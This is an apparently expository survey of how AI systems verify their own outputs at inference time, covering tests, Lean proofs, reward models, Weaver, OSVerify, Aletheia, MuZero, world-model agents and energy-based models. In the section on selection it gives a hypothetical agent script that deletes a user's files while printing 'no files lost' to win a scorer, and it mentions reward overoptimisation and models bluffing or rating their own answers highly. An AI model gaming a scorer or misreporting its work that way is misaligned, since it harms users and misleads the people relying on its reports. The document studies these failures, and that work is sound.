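The obvious verifier for a program is a set of tests that run it and compare its output with the expected result. Tests cover only some inputs, so a faulty program can pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers. Tests can also reject good programs. Brown and colleagues checked 122 programming-contest problems and found 35 where the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

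A formal proof checker does not have the first of these weaknesses. In Lean, the most widely used system of this kind for mathematics, the author writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a project in which Gemini wrote an informal proof, Claude Code helped turn it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, and the kernel made the final check. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August 2026, each with a Lean certificate. However, the kernel checks only the theorem as written in Lean, so a person still has to confirm that it expresses the intended question. Much mathematics is also hard to translate into Lean.

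Where neither tests nor proof checkers are available, engineers can train a network to score answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues did this for school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). A network that scores whole answers is called an outcome reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to train one. The first trains the network to predict whether an answer was marked right or wrong. The second uses pairs of answers in which one is better. If d is the better answer's score minus the other's, the network assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) to the correct ranking, and training raises this probability. For example, a difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88.

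A process reward model instead scores each step of the reasoning, given the problem and the steps before it. Its designers must decide whether the score measures the step's correctness or the chance of reaching the right answer from there. A true but useless line of algebra would score well by the first standard and poorly by the second. Liu and colleagues conclude that step scorers often choose better among long answers if reliable marks for individual steps exist, but such marks are expensive to collect. Trained scorers of both kinds often do worse on problems unlike those in their training, and a good result on a standard test of scorers does not guarantee good choices in best-of-N sampling.

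Majority vote needs no verifier, because the software simply returns the most common final answer. If the right answer has probability 0.2 and no wrong answer has more than 0.05, the right answer will win a large vote even though most individual answers are wrong. But if one wrong answer has probability 0.3, it will win instead, and more votes only make this more certain. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, which rules out proofs and essays.

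### How false acceptances limit accuracy

Suppose again that each answer is right with probability 0.2, and that the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are right and the verifier accepts 180 of them. It also accepts 160 of the 800 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability 180/340, or 0.53. Drawing more answers adds right and wrong acceptances in the same proportion, so this probability stays at 0.53.

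For the general case, let a be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A random answer is both right and accepted with probability pa, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. So

P(right, given accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

N does not appear in the formula. The odds that an accepted answer is right are p/(1 − p) × a/f, where the first factor is the generator's contribution and the second is the verifier's. In the example, the generator's odds are 0.25 and the verifier multiplies them by 4.5. Accepting every right answer would raise the final probability only from 0.53 to 0.56, while cutting false acceptances from 20% to 2% would raise it to 0.92.

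The same verifier becomes much less useful as questions get harder. The table gives the probability that an accepted answer is right when the verifier accepts 90% of right answers.

| Share of answers that are right | 20% of wrong answers accepted | 2% accepted | 0.2% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.82 |

Drawing more samples raises the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. With ten draws, the lenient verifier accepts at least one 98% of the time, and the system gives a right answer 52% of the time and a wrong one 46%. With the stricter verifier, the system gives a right answer 81% of the time and a wrong one 7%, and abstains the rest of the time.

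Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. They let models resample until a program passed the basic tests, then ran a far larger set of hidden tests on it. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the hidden ones. For some of these models, programs that passed the basic tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the ceiling applies to any generator whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

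They also found that the share of returned answers that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Under the formula, this share does not rise for a single question, but it can rise across a set that mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions have p = 0.8, half have p = 0.01, and the verifier is the lenient one above. After one draw per question, 75% of the accepted answers are right. If the system keeps drawing until it has an accepted answer to every question, the figure drops to 50%, because the answers accepted later are almost all to hard questions, and only 4% of accepted answers to hard questions are right.

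This makes it important to know when to stop sampling. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, returning an answer that is right with probability q earns q − c(1 − q) points on average. That is positive only when q is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.8, so a system whose accepted answers are right 53% of the time should always abstain. Stroebl and colleagues applied the same scoring to four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five, even when computation was not penalized.

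### How selection finds the verifier's errors

A verifier's numerical score reflects an answer's real quality plus some error by the verifier. When the system returns the highest-scoring answer from a large batch, that answer is usually good but also overrated.

Suppose a verifier's score is the sum of an answer's quality and an error, which are independent and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then 2.2 on average among 10 answers and 4.6 among 1,000, and on average half of it is error. The answer chosen from the larger batch is better, with an average quality of 2.3 instead of 1.1, but its score also exceeds its quality by about twice as much.

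Sampling more answers can also lower quality. Suppose the scorer for the disk-space agent gives top marks to any script that prints "no files lost", and one script in 1,000 deletes the user's work and prints this anyway. A batch of 10 will contain such a script about 1% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 about 63% of the time. The scorer will rank that script above good scripts that do not print the message. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that optimising against an imperfect scorer can make the true results worse.

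A warning sign is a verifier's score that keeps rising with N while an independent measure of quality, one that plays no part in the selection, levels off or falls. Stroebl and colleagues could see the false acceptances only because they had the hidden tests, and they point out that using the basic tests for both selection and evaluation would have concealed them. The wrongly accepted programs were also worse in ways that no test covered, such as breaking naming rules in the instructions more often than correct programs did.

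One remedy is to stop increasing N when the independent measure peaks. Another is to give some weight to the generator's preference, as the softer rule in the disk-space example does. Under that rule, a script that the generator proposes once in 1,000 tries is still unlikely to be chosen unless its score is extremely high. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim to make the verifier more accurate, which neither remedy does.

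### Weaver: combining weak verifiers

Several poor verifiers can together make a good one if they make different mistakes. Two verifiers might each accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the odds that an answer is right start at 0.25 and one verifier accepts it, the probability that it is right is 0.53. If both accept it and their errors are independent, the odds become 0.25 × 4.5 × 4.5, a probability of 0.84. If the second verifier always makes the same mistakes as the first, its approval leaves the probability at 0.53.

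More accurate verifiers should also get more weight. When a verifier that accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right rise by a factor of only 1.2, so its vote should count for little. A simple average gives it as much influence as the best verifier. But estimating each verifier's accuracy normally takes thousands of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

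Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver that needs very few. It turns every score into a vote to accept or reject, drops verifiers that look unreliable, and estimates the accuracy of the others from how often they agree. If two verifiers make independent errors, then

P(both accept) = p·a₁·a₂ + (1 − p)·f₁·f₂,

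where the subscripts refer to the two verifiers. Counting votes gives the left side, and a marked sample of about 1% of the data gives p. Weaver then searches for the acceptance rates that best fit such equations for all pairs of verifiers at once. With those rates, it can calculate the probability that each answer is right and return the most probable one.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The verifiers were 33 openly available models of up to 72 billion parameters. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average. Majority vote reached 72.2% and Weaver reached 87.7%. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. The "gap" in the paper's title is the remaining distance from a perfect verifier, whereas the term earlier referred to the gain from filtering. Three of the four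 sets are multiple choice, so a hundred attempts can include the right option by luck, and the perfect verifier's score therefore somewhat overstates the generator's ability.

Weaver's equations assume that the verifiers make independent errors, but language models often fail on the same questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains shrank as they added verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples. Weaver also performed poorly on a set of very difficult competition problems, where few of the answers were right, as the bottom row of the table above would suggest. Running dozens of verifiers on every answer also takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, the researchers trained a network of 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's scores, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy.

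### Checking one suspected error at a time

When right answers are rare and an expert must read everything the verifier accepts, false acceptances waste the expert's time. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measure the expert's workload as the number of accepted answers per right one, which is 1 divided by the probability in the formula. They look for a verifier that rejects as many wrong answers as possible while rejecting no more than a small share of the right ones, such as 5%.

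Asking a language model to judge a proof many times and counting the votes helps only up to a point, because the model keeps overlooking the same flaws. Nie and colleagues' method, OSVerify, uses an error proposer and a validator. The proposer looks for possible mistakes in the whole proof, then in its halves, and then in smaller and smaller pieces. The validator decides whether each suspected mistake is real and whether it invalidates the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator confirms even one serious mistake. The researchers expected a specific objection to be easier to judge than a whole proof, and their measurements support this. On research-level problems, the same model's AUROC (a measure of how well it separates good cases from bad, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for individual objections.

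The researchers set the rejection threshold so that at most 5% of right answers were lost. With that limit, repeated votes by the model gpt-oss-120b rejected 38% of wrong answers to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. OSVerify rejected 70%, and 90% after its validator was trained further. If one proof in 20 were right, an expert using voting would read about 13 accepted proofs for each right one, compared with about 3 using the trained version. The improvement was smaller on the research-level problems, from 36% to 62%. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers set the threshold using answers whose correctness they already knew. Anyone using the method on open problems would have to choose the threshold beforehand and might lose more of the right answers.

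### Aletheia: generating, checking and revising proofs

The methods so far either keep an answer or discard it. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a mathematics agent that runs on Gemini Deep Think, can also repair one. In *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, Luong and Mirrokni (2026) describe how a generator writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and a verifier checks it for flaws. Aletheia returns the proof if the verifier approves it. A proof with minor faults goes to a reviser and then back to the verifier. If the proof has a critical flaw, Aletheia abandons it and the generator starts again. If no proof passes within a set number of attempts, Aletheia reports that it has no solution.

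All three parts of Aletheia use a Gemini base model, so it comes close to a model judging its own answers. Feng, Trinh and colleagues found that a model can recognise flaws it had overlooked once the check is separate from the reasoning trace that led to the answer (*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, 2026). They suggest that training may encourage a model to bluff when it doesn't know, or that a long trace may make a wrong conclusion look well supported, but they did not test these explanations. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) also aims for mathematical reasoning that a model can verify for itself.

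Aletheia scored 93% on 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than Deep Think scored with the same base model at any amount of computation that Feng and colleagues tried. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems and abstained on the rest. Over 82% of its answers were right, and abstaining makes the answers it does give more trustworthy.

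Open research problems were much harder. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as unsolved. The verifier accepted 212 answers, and mathematicians could reach a clear judgement on 200. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. According to the formula, a competent verifier could produce such a result. If one proof in 100 were right, and the verifier accepted 90% of right proofs and only 2% of wrong ones, about 31% of the proofs it accepted would be right. Feng and colleagues measured none of these rates, so this example is only an illustration.

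Only 13 of the 63 technically correct answers addressed the question Erdős intended. The other 50 relied on interpretations that made the problems trivial or irrelevant. The proofs were valid for the problems as Aletheia interpreted them, so the verifier had the wrong objective. A Lean certificate would not have helped if the formal statement contained the same misinterpretation.

Feng and colleagues also ran Deep Think without Aletheia's loop on the 13 problems that Aletheia had solved. It solved 8 of them with about twice the computation. The comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems that Aletheia solved, and Deep Think might have solved others that Aletheia missed.

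A cleaner trial came in February 2026 with FirstProof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. In a separate 2026 report, Feng and colleagues write that Aletheia solved six of them according to most of the experts who assessed each answer, though the experts disagreed on one. They report that it returned nothing for the other four. The total of six combines two runs with different base models. Both runs answered the same six problems, but one got four right and the other five, and experts picked the better answer to each problem afterwards. Aletheia's verifier had approved all three failed answers.

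## Building simulation and revision into the system

Aletheia's verifier checks a finished proof, and a failed proof wastes only computation, but many actions have worse consequences when they go wrong. Guo, Domingues and colleagues point out in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (2025) that an agent can't place several orders for one shopping request and keep the best. It has to choose before it acts, so it needs to predict what each action would do. Some designs therefore include a learned simulator. Others revise an answer inside the network before any of it becomes text.

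### MuZero: planning with a learned simulator

A chess program can search ahead because the rules tell it exactly what each move does. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, described MuZero, a program from DeepMind that learns to predict the effects of its moves instead. It has three learned functions:

s₀ = h(observations)

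(r₁, s₁) = g(s₀, a₁)

(p₁, v₁) = f(s₁)

The first, h, turns what MuZero has observed, such as a Go board or the screen of a video game, into an internal state s₀. The second, g, takes that state and a candidate move a₁, and predicts the immediate reward r₁ and the next internal state s₁. The third, f, takes a state and estimates how promising each possible next move is (p₁) and how much total reward will follow (v₁). Applying g to s₁ and another move extends the prediction by one step.

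Suppose MuZero compares two sequences of two moves and gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step before. The first sequence has predicted rewards of 0 and 1 and leads to a state with a value of 5, so its total is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5, or 4.95. The second has predicted rewards of 2 and 0 and leads to a state with a value of 2, for a total of 3.62. The first sequence is better, even though its first move has a predicted reward of 0.

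Scoring every possible sequence would take too long, so MuZero uses a tree search. Each simulation starts from the current state and follows moves that look promising or that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new state, MuZero estimates that state's value and uses the estimate to update the scores of the moves that led there. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, and is most likely to play the moves it has tried most often. This completes the loop, in which p proposes candidates, g simulates them, the predicted rewards and values act as the verifier, and the game's score is the objective.

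Training only requires MuZero's three functions to predict rewards, outcomes and the moves the search selects, over five steps, so its internal state does not have to resemble the board. Because the search usually finds better moves than the policy p alone, p gradually learns to propose those moves without searching. After training, MuZero played Atari games well even with a single simulation, which amounts to using p directly.

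MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that receives the rules, at chess and shogi, and did slightly better at Go with less computation per position. It also beat R2D2, the best previous Atari system, in 42 of 57 games. R2D2 learned without a simulator. On one of these games, Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero with no simulator or search. It learned more slowly and scored much lower than the full version, but it also used less computation per move because it didn't run the search that the full version ran for every move in training.

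### How simulator errors build up

A simulator that looks several steps ahead has to base each prediction on the one before. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, it will get ten steps in a row right only 60% of the time. When a simulator predicts quantities, such as the position of a robot's hand, the result depends on whether later steps enlarge earlier errors. Suppose each prediction adds an error of e, and each step multiplies the existing error by m. After k steps, the total error is

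e × (1 + m + m² + … + m^(k−1)).

If e is 1 millimetre, the error after ten steps is about 2 millimetres when m is 0.5, 10 millimetres when m is 1, and 113 millimetres when m is 1.5.

Searching more paths can make this worse, for the same reason that larger batches expose a verifier's mistakes. Some of the paths with the highest predicted scores will look good only because the simulator mispredicts their outcomes.

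In Go, MuZero played as well with its own simulator as AlphaZero did with a perfect one, even when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari games, searching longer helped only slightly, and the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations. The researchers suggest that the simulator may be less accurate in Atari, but the reason could also be that many of these games reward quick reactions more than long plans.

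Two features of MuZero limit the damage. During training, g works from its own predicted states for five steps, so it learns to produce output that stays useful when its input is a prediction. MuZero also starts a new search from the real situation before every move, so errors from one search do not carry over into the next.

Another remedy is to look only a short way ahead. Li and colleagues note that a shallow search takes little computation but misses later consequences, while the number of futures to explore grows exponentially with depth. With five candidates at every step, looking one step ahead takes 5 predictions and looking three steps ahead takes 155 (5 + 25 + 125).

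*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes an agent that takes the riskier option of simulating a whole series of tool calls (instructions for other software to carry out) and revising the plan before executing any of them. One of its examples includes a call named getNetworks. If the simulator invented a network in reply, later calls in the plan could depend on a network that doesn't exist.

### Predicting whether a tool call will succeed

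Guo and colleagues avoid long chains of predictions by simulating a single tool call. They trained Command R7B, a small language model from Cohere, both to write tool calls and to predict what the software would return. For the prediction task, they used records of earlier calls, including failed ones.

In self-verification sampling, the model responds to a user's request by writing k candidate tool calls and predicting the result of each. It then makes the call it considers most likely to succeed. The same model generates the calls and simulates their results. The simulation also serves as verification, because the results fall into only two classes, pass and error, and each call's score is the model's probability of a pass. With only these classes, the model can predict that a payment request will fail, but not that a successful payment will leave the account empty.

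The researchers used version 2 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of whether models make the right tool call for a request, or none if no tool fits. They trained the model on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

| Training and method | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| No training in predicting results, most likely response | 80.2% |
| Trained to predict results, most likely response | 86.7% |
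| Trained to predict results, one random draw | 84.3% |
| Trained to predict results, best of 4 | 87.7% |
| Trained to predict results, best of 64 | 88.4% |

Most of the improvement came from training the model to predict results, which adds no computation when the model responds. Choosing among 64 candidates improved the score by less than 2 percentage points over using the most likely response, and more than half of that gain came from the first four candidates. An average that weights three categories of prompt equally rises more, from 83.6% to 90.7%, but almost all of that increase comes from a category with only 20 test prompts.

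Generating two candidates and choosing the better one made the model more consistent. When the model responded to each prompt 32 times, all 32 responses were correct for 67% of prompts without this step and 78% with it. The step doubled the number of calls needed to write responses and also required predictions.

The model can also refuse requests. When it had to refuse unless it gave some candidate more than a 92% chance of passing, about 94.5% of its answers were correct. It refused 24% of requests with one candidate and 13% with 64, so with 64 it answered about 82% of all requests correctly and 5% wrongly. Guo and colleagues found that it also rejected many calls that would have worked. Because the training and test prompts came from the same benchmark, these figures may not carry over to unfamiliar tools.

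### Web agents that compare predicted pages

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes an agent in which GPT-4o proposes five actions at each step, such as clicking a link or filling in a box. A separate model with 8 billion parameters predicts how each action would change the page, not just whether it would succeed, and GPT-4o reads these predictions before choosing an action. GPT-4o is therefore both generator and verifier, and the user's instruction is the objective. Many of the agents that Qian and colleagues tested neglected their simulators, but this agent can't because the loop runs at every step.

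Most of a web page stays the same after a click. A simulator that reproduces the whole page can obscure the one change that matters, and one that summarizes the page can leave it out. The researchers instead trained their simulator with a matching task. A second language model, the judge, was given the simulator's description and two real pages, one produced by the action and the other by a different action from the same starting point. The simulator was rewarded if the judge picked the right page from the description alone.

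On new examples, the judge picked the right page 80.8% of the time. When the researchers instead trained the same base model on the same data to reproduce the full page, the judge was right 47.8% of the time, no better than guessing. The 80.8% accuracy is for one step, and if three steps in a row each had that accuracy independently, all three predictions would be right 53% of the time.

On the 165 web tasks of WebArena-Lite, GPT-4o succeeded at 13.9% when it chose actions directly, 21.8% when it chose among five candidates, and 28.5% when it also had the predictions. Adding the predictions led to 11 more successes. Each version also used more computation than the one before. Using the extra computation to generate more candidates instead of predictions might have achieved some of the same gain, but the experiment did not test this.

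Less useful predictions had mixed effects. In a separate test, a smaller model ranked one good action against four bad ones. Predictions from WebWorld-8B, an earlier simulator, reduced how often the model ranked the good action above a given bad one, from 77.6% to 75.6%. But they increased how often it ranked the good action above all four, from 42.8% to 51.5%. This can happen if the predictions concentrate the mistakes in fewer cases. The new simulator improved both figures.

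Good predictions can't supply a better option if every candidate is bad, as when the disk-space agent proposes only emptying the temporary folder. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes an agent that can revise its candidates in this situation. The agent simulates one action ahead, and a judge gives each predicted result a confidence score and a reason. If every score is low, the generator uses the reasons to propose new actions.

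### Energy-based transformers

The agents above choose among complete candidates. A network can also start with a poor answer and improve it in small steps, using the verifier to decide the direction of each step.

In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues describe a network that takes an input x and a candidate answer y and returns a single number, the energy E(x, y). The better y fits x, the lower the energy. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a set of probabilities for the next token. The network starts with a random y and repeatedly replaces it with

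y − a × (gradient of E).

The gradient points in the direction that raises the energy fastest, so subtracting it from y lowers the energy. The number a sets the step size.

Suppose y is a single number and the energy is (y − 2)². The gradient is then 2(y − 2). If a = 0.25 and y starts at 10, y moves to 6, 4, 3 and then 2.5, while the energy falls from 64 to 16, 4, 1 and then 0.25.

The energy is the verifier, and the random start and downhill steps together act as the generator. There is no simulator, because the network scores the answer directly. The objective is how well a continuation fits the preceding text, as learned from the training data, so a common misconception could have lower energy than the truth.

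The network can use extra computation either by taking more steps or by starting from several random points and keeping the result with the lowest energy. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the second method is best-of-N sampling with the negative of the energy as the score.

Errors in the steps do not necessarily build up as they do in a simulator. If a slip in the example moved y to 5 instead of 4, the next step would take it to 3.5 instead of 3, and the error would keep halving, which corresponds to an m of 0.5 in the earlier formula. Taking more steps would not correct an error in the energy itself. If the right answer were 3, the network would still approach 2.

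Training runs the network for a few steps from a random y, then adjusts the energy so that the same steps will end closer to the actual next token. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses about 6 operations per parameter for each training token. Gladstone and colleagues estimate that each energy step uses about 20, so training with two steps takes 6.66 times as much computation as training an ordinary transformer of the same size.

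The researchers compared an energy-based model with an ordinary one on four sets of text unlike the training data. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The energy-based model had lower perplexity on three of the four sets, including school mathematics problems (43.3 against 49.6), but did slightly worse on text like its training data. Extra steps and restarts improved its predictions by up to 29%.

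The ordinary model did not improve at all with extra computation, but it could not use more computation on a single token, and the models were too small to benefit from writing out their reasoning. We therefore can't infer from the 29% figure how the energy-based model would compare with a larger ordinary model that used the same total computation. The benefit of choosing the lowest-energy answer grew as training continued, but only on one of the benchmarks.

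Gladstone and colleagues also report that the energy-based models improved slightly faster than ordinary ones as training computation grew, and they expect energy-based models to be better at the scale of modern language models. But a model that improves faster can still be worse at every size tested so far. Their largest model had 800 million parameters, so the forecast depends on the trend continuing to models about 1,000 times larger.

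The method also had trouble when one input had many good answers. In small tests of generating images from captions, it often produced blurred pictures, probably because training averaged several good answers.

### Energy-based reasoners

A follow-up, *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), applies the downhill steps to the network's internal state and decodes an answer from the final state. On a set of hard Sudokus, a network with 1.8 million parameters solved 99.4% in one attempt and 99.9% when it kept the lowest-energy result of five attempts. In a test with eight attempts per puzzle, stopping each attempt once the gradient became small cut computation by a factor of about 11, and accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

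To test whether the energy mattered, the researchers replaced the downhill steps with an update that the network learned directly. Accuracy fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. This drop probably overstates the benefit of the energy, because they still used training methods they had designed for the energy-based version. Other networks with directly learned updates solved between 87% and 98% of the same Sudokus in one attempt, though they were several times larger.

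The new method also did better on problems with many solutions. When placing queens on a 10 × 10 chessboard so that none attacked another, it found 92% of the possible solutions in 20 attempts, compared with 57.5% for the best earlier method.

At comparable accuracy on Sudoku, the network used up to 345 times less computation than EqR, which needed 128 attempts per puzzle. It was also more accurate than the networks it was compared with for any given amount of training computation. But these were all small puzzle-solving networks, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work in a language model. It also isn't an independent replication of the energy-based transformer, since three researchers worked on both. *NRGPT* (2025), from a separate line of work, builds energy into a GPT-style language model, but its design is too different to count as a replication.

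### Repeating layers without a verifier

The update in the numerical example, y − 0.25 × 2(y − 2), simplifies to y/2 + 1. A network could learn this simpler rule directly. Starting at 10, it would still produce 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, but it would never compute an energy, so it would have no score for comparing two candidates.

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, learn updates of this kind. They run the same block of layers several times before producing each token, and each run starts from the activations the previous run produced. This adds successive steps of computation without adding parameters or generating more text. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained one such language model as a proof of concept. Repeating the block more times greatly improved its performance on reasoning tasks. The number of repeats needed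 for its activations to settle depended on the text, and they tended to reach the same result from different starting values.

A system that settles on an answer has not necessarily checked it. For example, repeatedly replacing y with y/2 + 1 approaches 2 from any starting value, whether or not 2 is the right answer. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that HRM, a recurrent network for puzzles, sometimes settles on a wrong solution and stays there.

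Gladstone and colleagues argue that recurrent models in effect learn the gradient of an energy that they never compute. An update rule can always be described this way when the state is a single number, but not always when the state consists of many. For example, a rule that moves a state around a circle can't lower the same energy at every step, because the state returns to where it began. A repeated block might still learn to compare candidates, just as a game-playing network might learn to look ahead without being designed to plan, but repeating a block doesn't guarantee that it will.

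Engineers can add a verifier to a recurrent model. HRM and a smaller network called TRM each have an extra output that estimates whether the current solution is right. This output determines when the network stops, but it does not guide the next update. PTRM, which builds on TRM, runs the network 100 times with random noise and uses this output to choose a solution. It solved 98.8% of the hard Sudokus, compared with 87.4% for a single run of TRM.

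Continuous latent reasoning instead repeats the computation across positions in the text. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues described one such method, Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Coconut feeds the model's activations back in as input, in place of a chosen token, for several steps before the model returns to writing text. The activations can carry more information than a single token and might represent several options at once. But Coconut has no built-in verifier either, and people can't read its intermediate steps as they can a reasoning trace.

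*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares the resources the two approaches use. Each step of continuous latent reasoning adds a position to the model's input, as a written token would, whereas repeating layers adds none. The fairest comparison for Coconut is therefore a written reasoning trace with the same number of steps.

The fairest comparison for a recurrent model is an ordinary model that does the same amount of computation. If a recurrent model improves with more repeats, the gain may come only from the extra computation, which a larger ordinary model might have used better. *SMELT* (2026) matches the two by making the recurrent model narrower. Computation per token grows roughly with the number of layers run multiplied by the square of their width. For example, a looped version of a 12-layer model with a width of 1,280 might run its middle six layers twice, for a total of 18 layers,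 so *SMELT* reduces its width to 1,056. This brings its computation per token to within 3% of the ordinary model's. *SMELT* also keeps the total number of parameters almost equal.

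## Using the model as its own verifier

The energy-based and recurrent networks described above need special training. It takes much less work to ask an ordinary language model whether the answer it has just given is right. The model then serves as both generator and verifier, with no change to its parameters.

Self-checking is limited because the model relies on the same training to produce an answer and to check it. If a model has learned the common misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer and probably approve it when asked to check. A slip in a long multiplication is easier to catch, because the model can redo the calculation and may not make the same mistake again. We should therefore expect self-checking to help most when checking an answer takes different steps from producing it.

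### Judging, filtering and revising

The simplest method is to show the model a question with its own answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. The confidence score is the probability of "True" as the next token, divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) traces the method to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022.

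The software can also use these judgments to filter many answers, as in best-of-N sampling or resampling. The model can replace the true/false judgment with an explanation followed by a score from 1 to 10, or it can compare answers in pairs until one remains.

A model can also critique its own answer and then revise it. *Self-Refine* (2023) prompts the model for an answer, then for feedback on it, and then for a new version that uses the feedback. The last two steps repeat, usually for a fixed number of rounds or until quality levels off, according to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). Revision can produce an answer that the model did not give at first, but it can also make a correct answer wrong.

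### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures what a model gains from judging its own answers. The researchers reweight the answers by the model's judgment of each, as the softer rule in the disk-space example does with scores. A simple filter gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers a weight of 0. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy after this reweighting minus the accuracy before it.

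Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a question are right, and its self-check accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Then 18% of all its answers are right and accepted, and 40% are wrong and accepted. Accuracy among accepted answers is 18/58, or about 31%, so the gap between accuracy with and without the check is 11 percentage points. If the self-check also accepted 90% of the wrong answers, it would discard a tenth of both right and wrong answers, and the gap would be zero because accuracy would stay at 20%.

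With p, a and f as in the earlier accuracy formula (the share of answers that are right, and the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts),

gap = p(1 − p)(a − f) / (pa + (1 − p)f).

The gap is negative if the model accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, because a filter can't improve a set of answers that are all wrong or all right. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. In the example, the relative gap is 0.11/0.80, or 0.14.

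The experiments used base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model gave 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. In mathematics, medium and large models had positive gaps when they wrote out their reasoning before judging. Small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the older Llama-2 7B, had no positive gap with nearly all methods. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in training.

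Other tasks gave different results, as these figures for the Qwen-2 family show.

| Task | Measure | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Accuracy | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Trivia questions | Gap, in percentage points | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | Accuracy | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | Gap, in percentage points | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

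The models gained almost nothing on trivia, which fits the idea that checking a fact draws on the same memory as stating it. On Sudoku, the largest model nearly tripled its accuracy, while the smaller ones gained nothing. Low accuracy explains only part of that failure, because the 7-billion-parameter model would still have gained about 1.6 points with the self-check in the example above. A task that is easy to check in theory can therefore still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw mathematical checking in their training data but not Sudoku checking, although they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

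In pairings of different models, the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, because larger generators made mistakes that were harder to spot. A larger model that checks its own answers is therefore a better judge, but it also has more difficult cases to judge.

### High marks for its own answers

When models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, every model that Song and colleagues tested gave 10 more often than any other score. High scores do no harm if right answers still score higher than wrong ones, but many answers of both kinds score at the top of the scale. If a self-check accepts 98% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, accuracy in the example rises only from 0.20 to 0.21. Raising the threshold for accepting an answer helped in Song and colleagues' tests.

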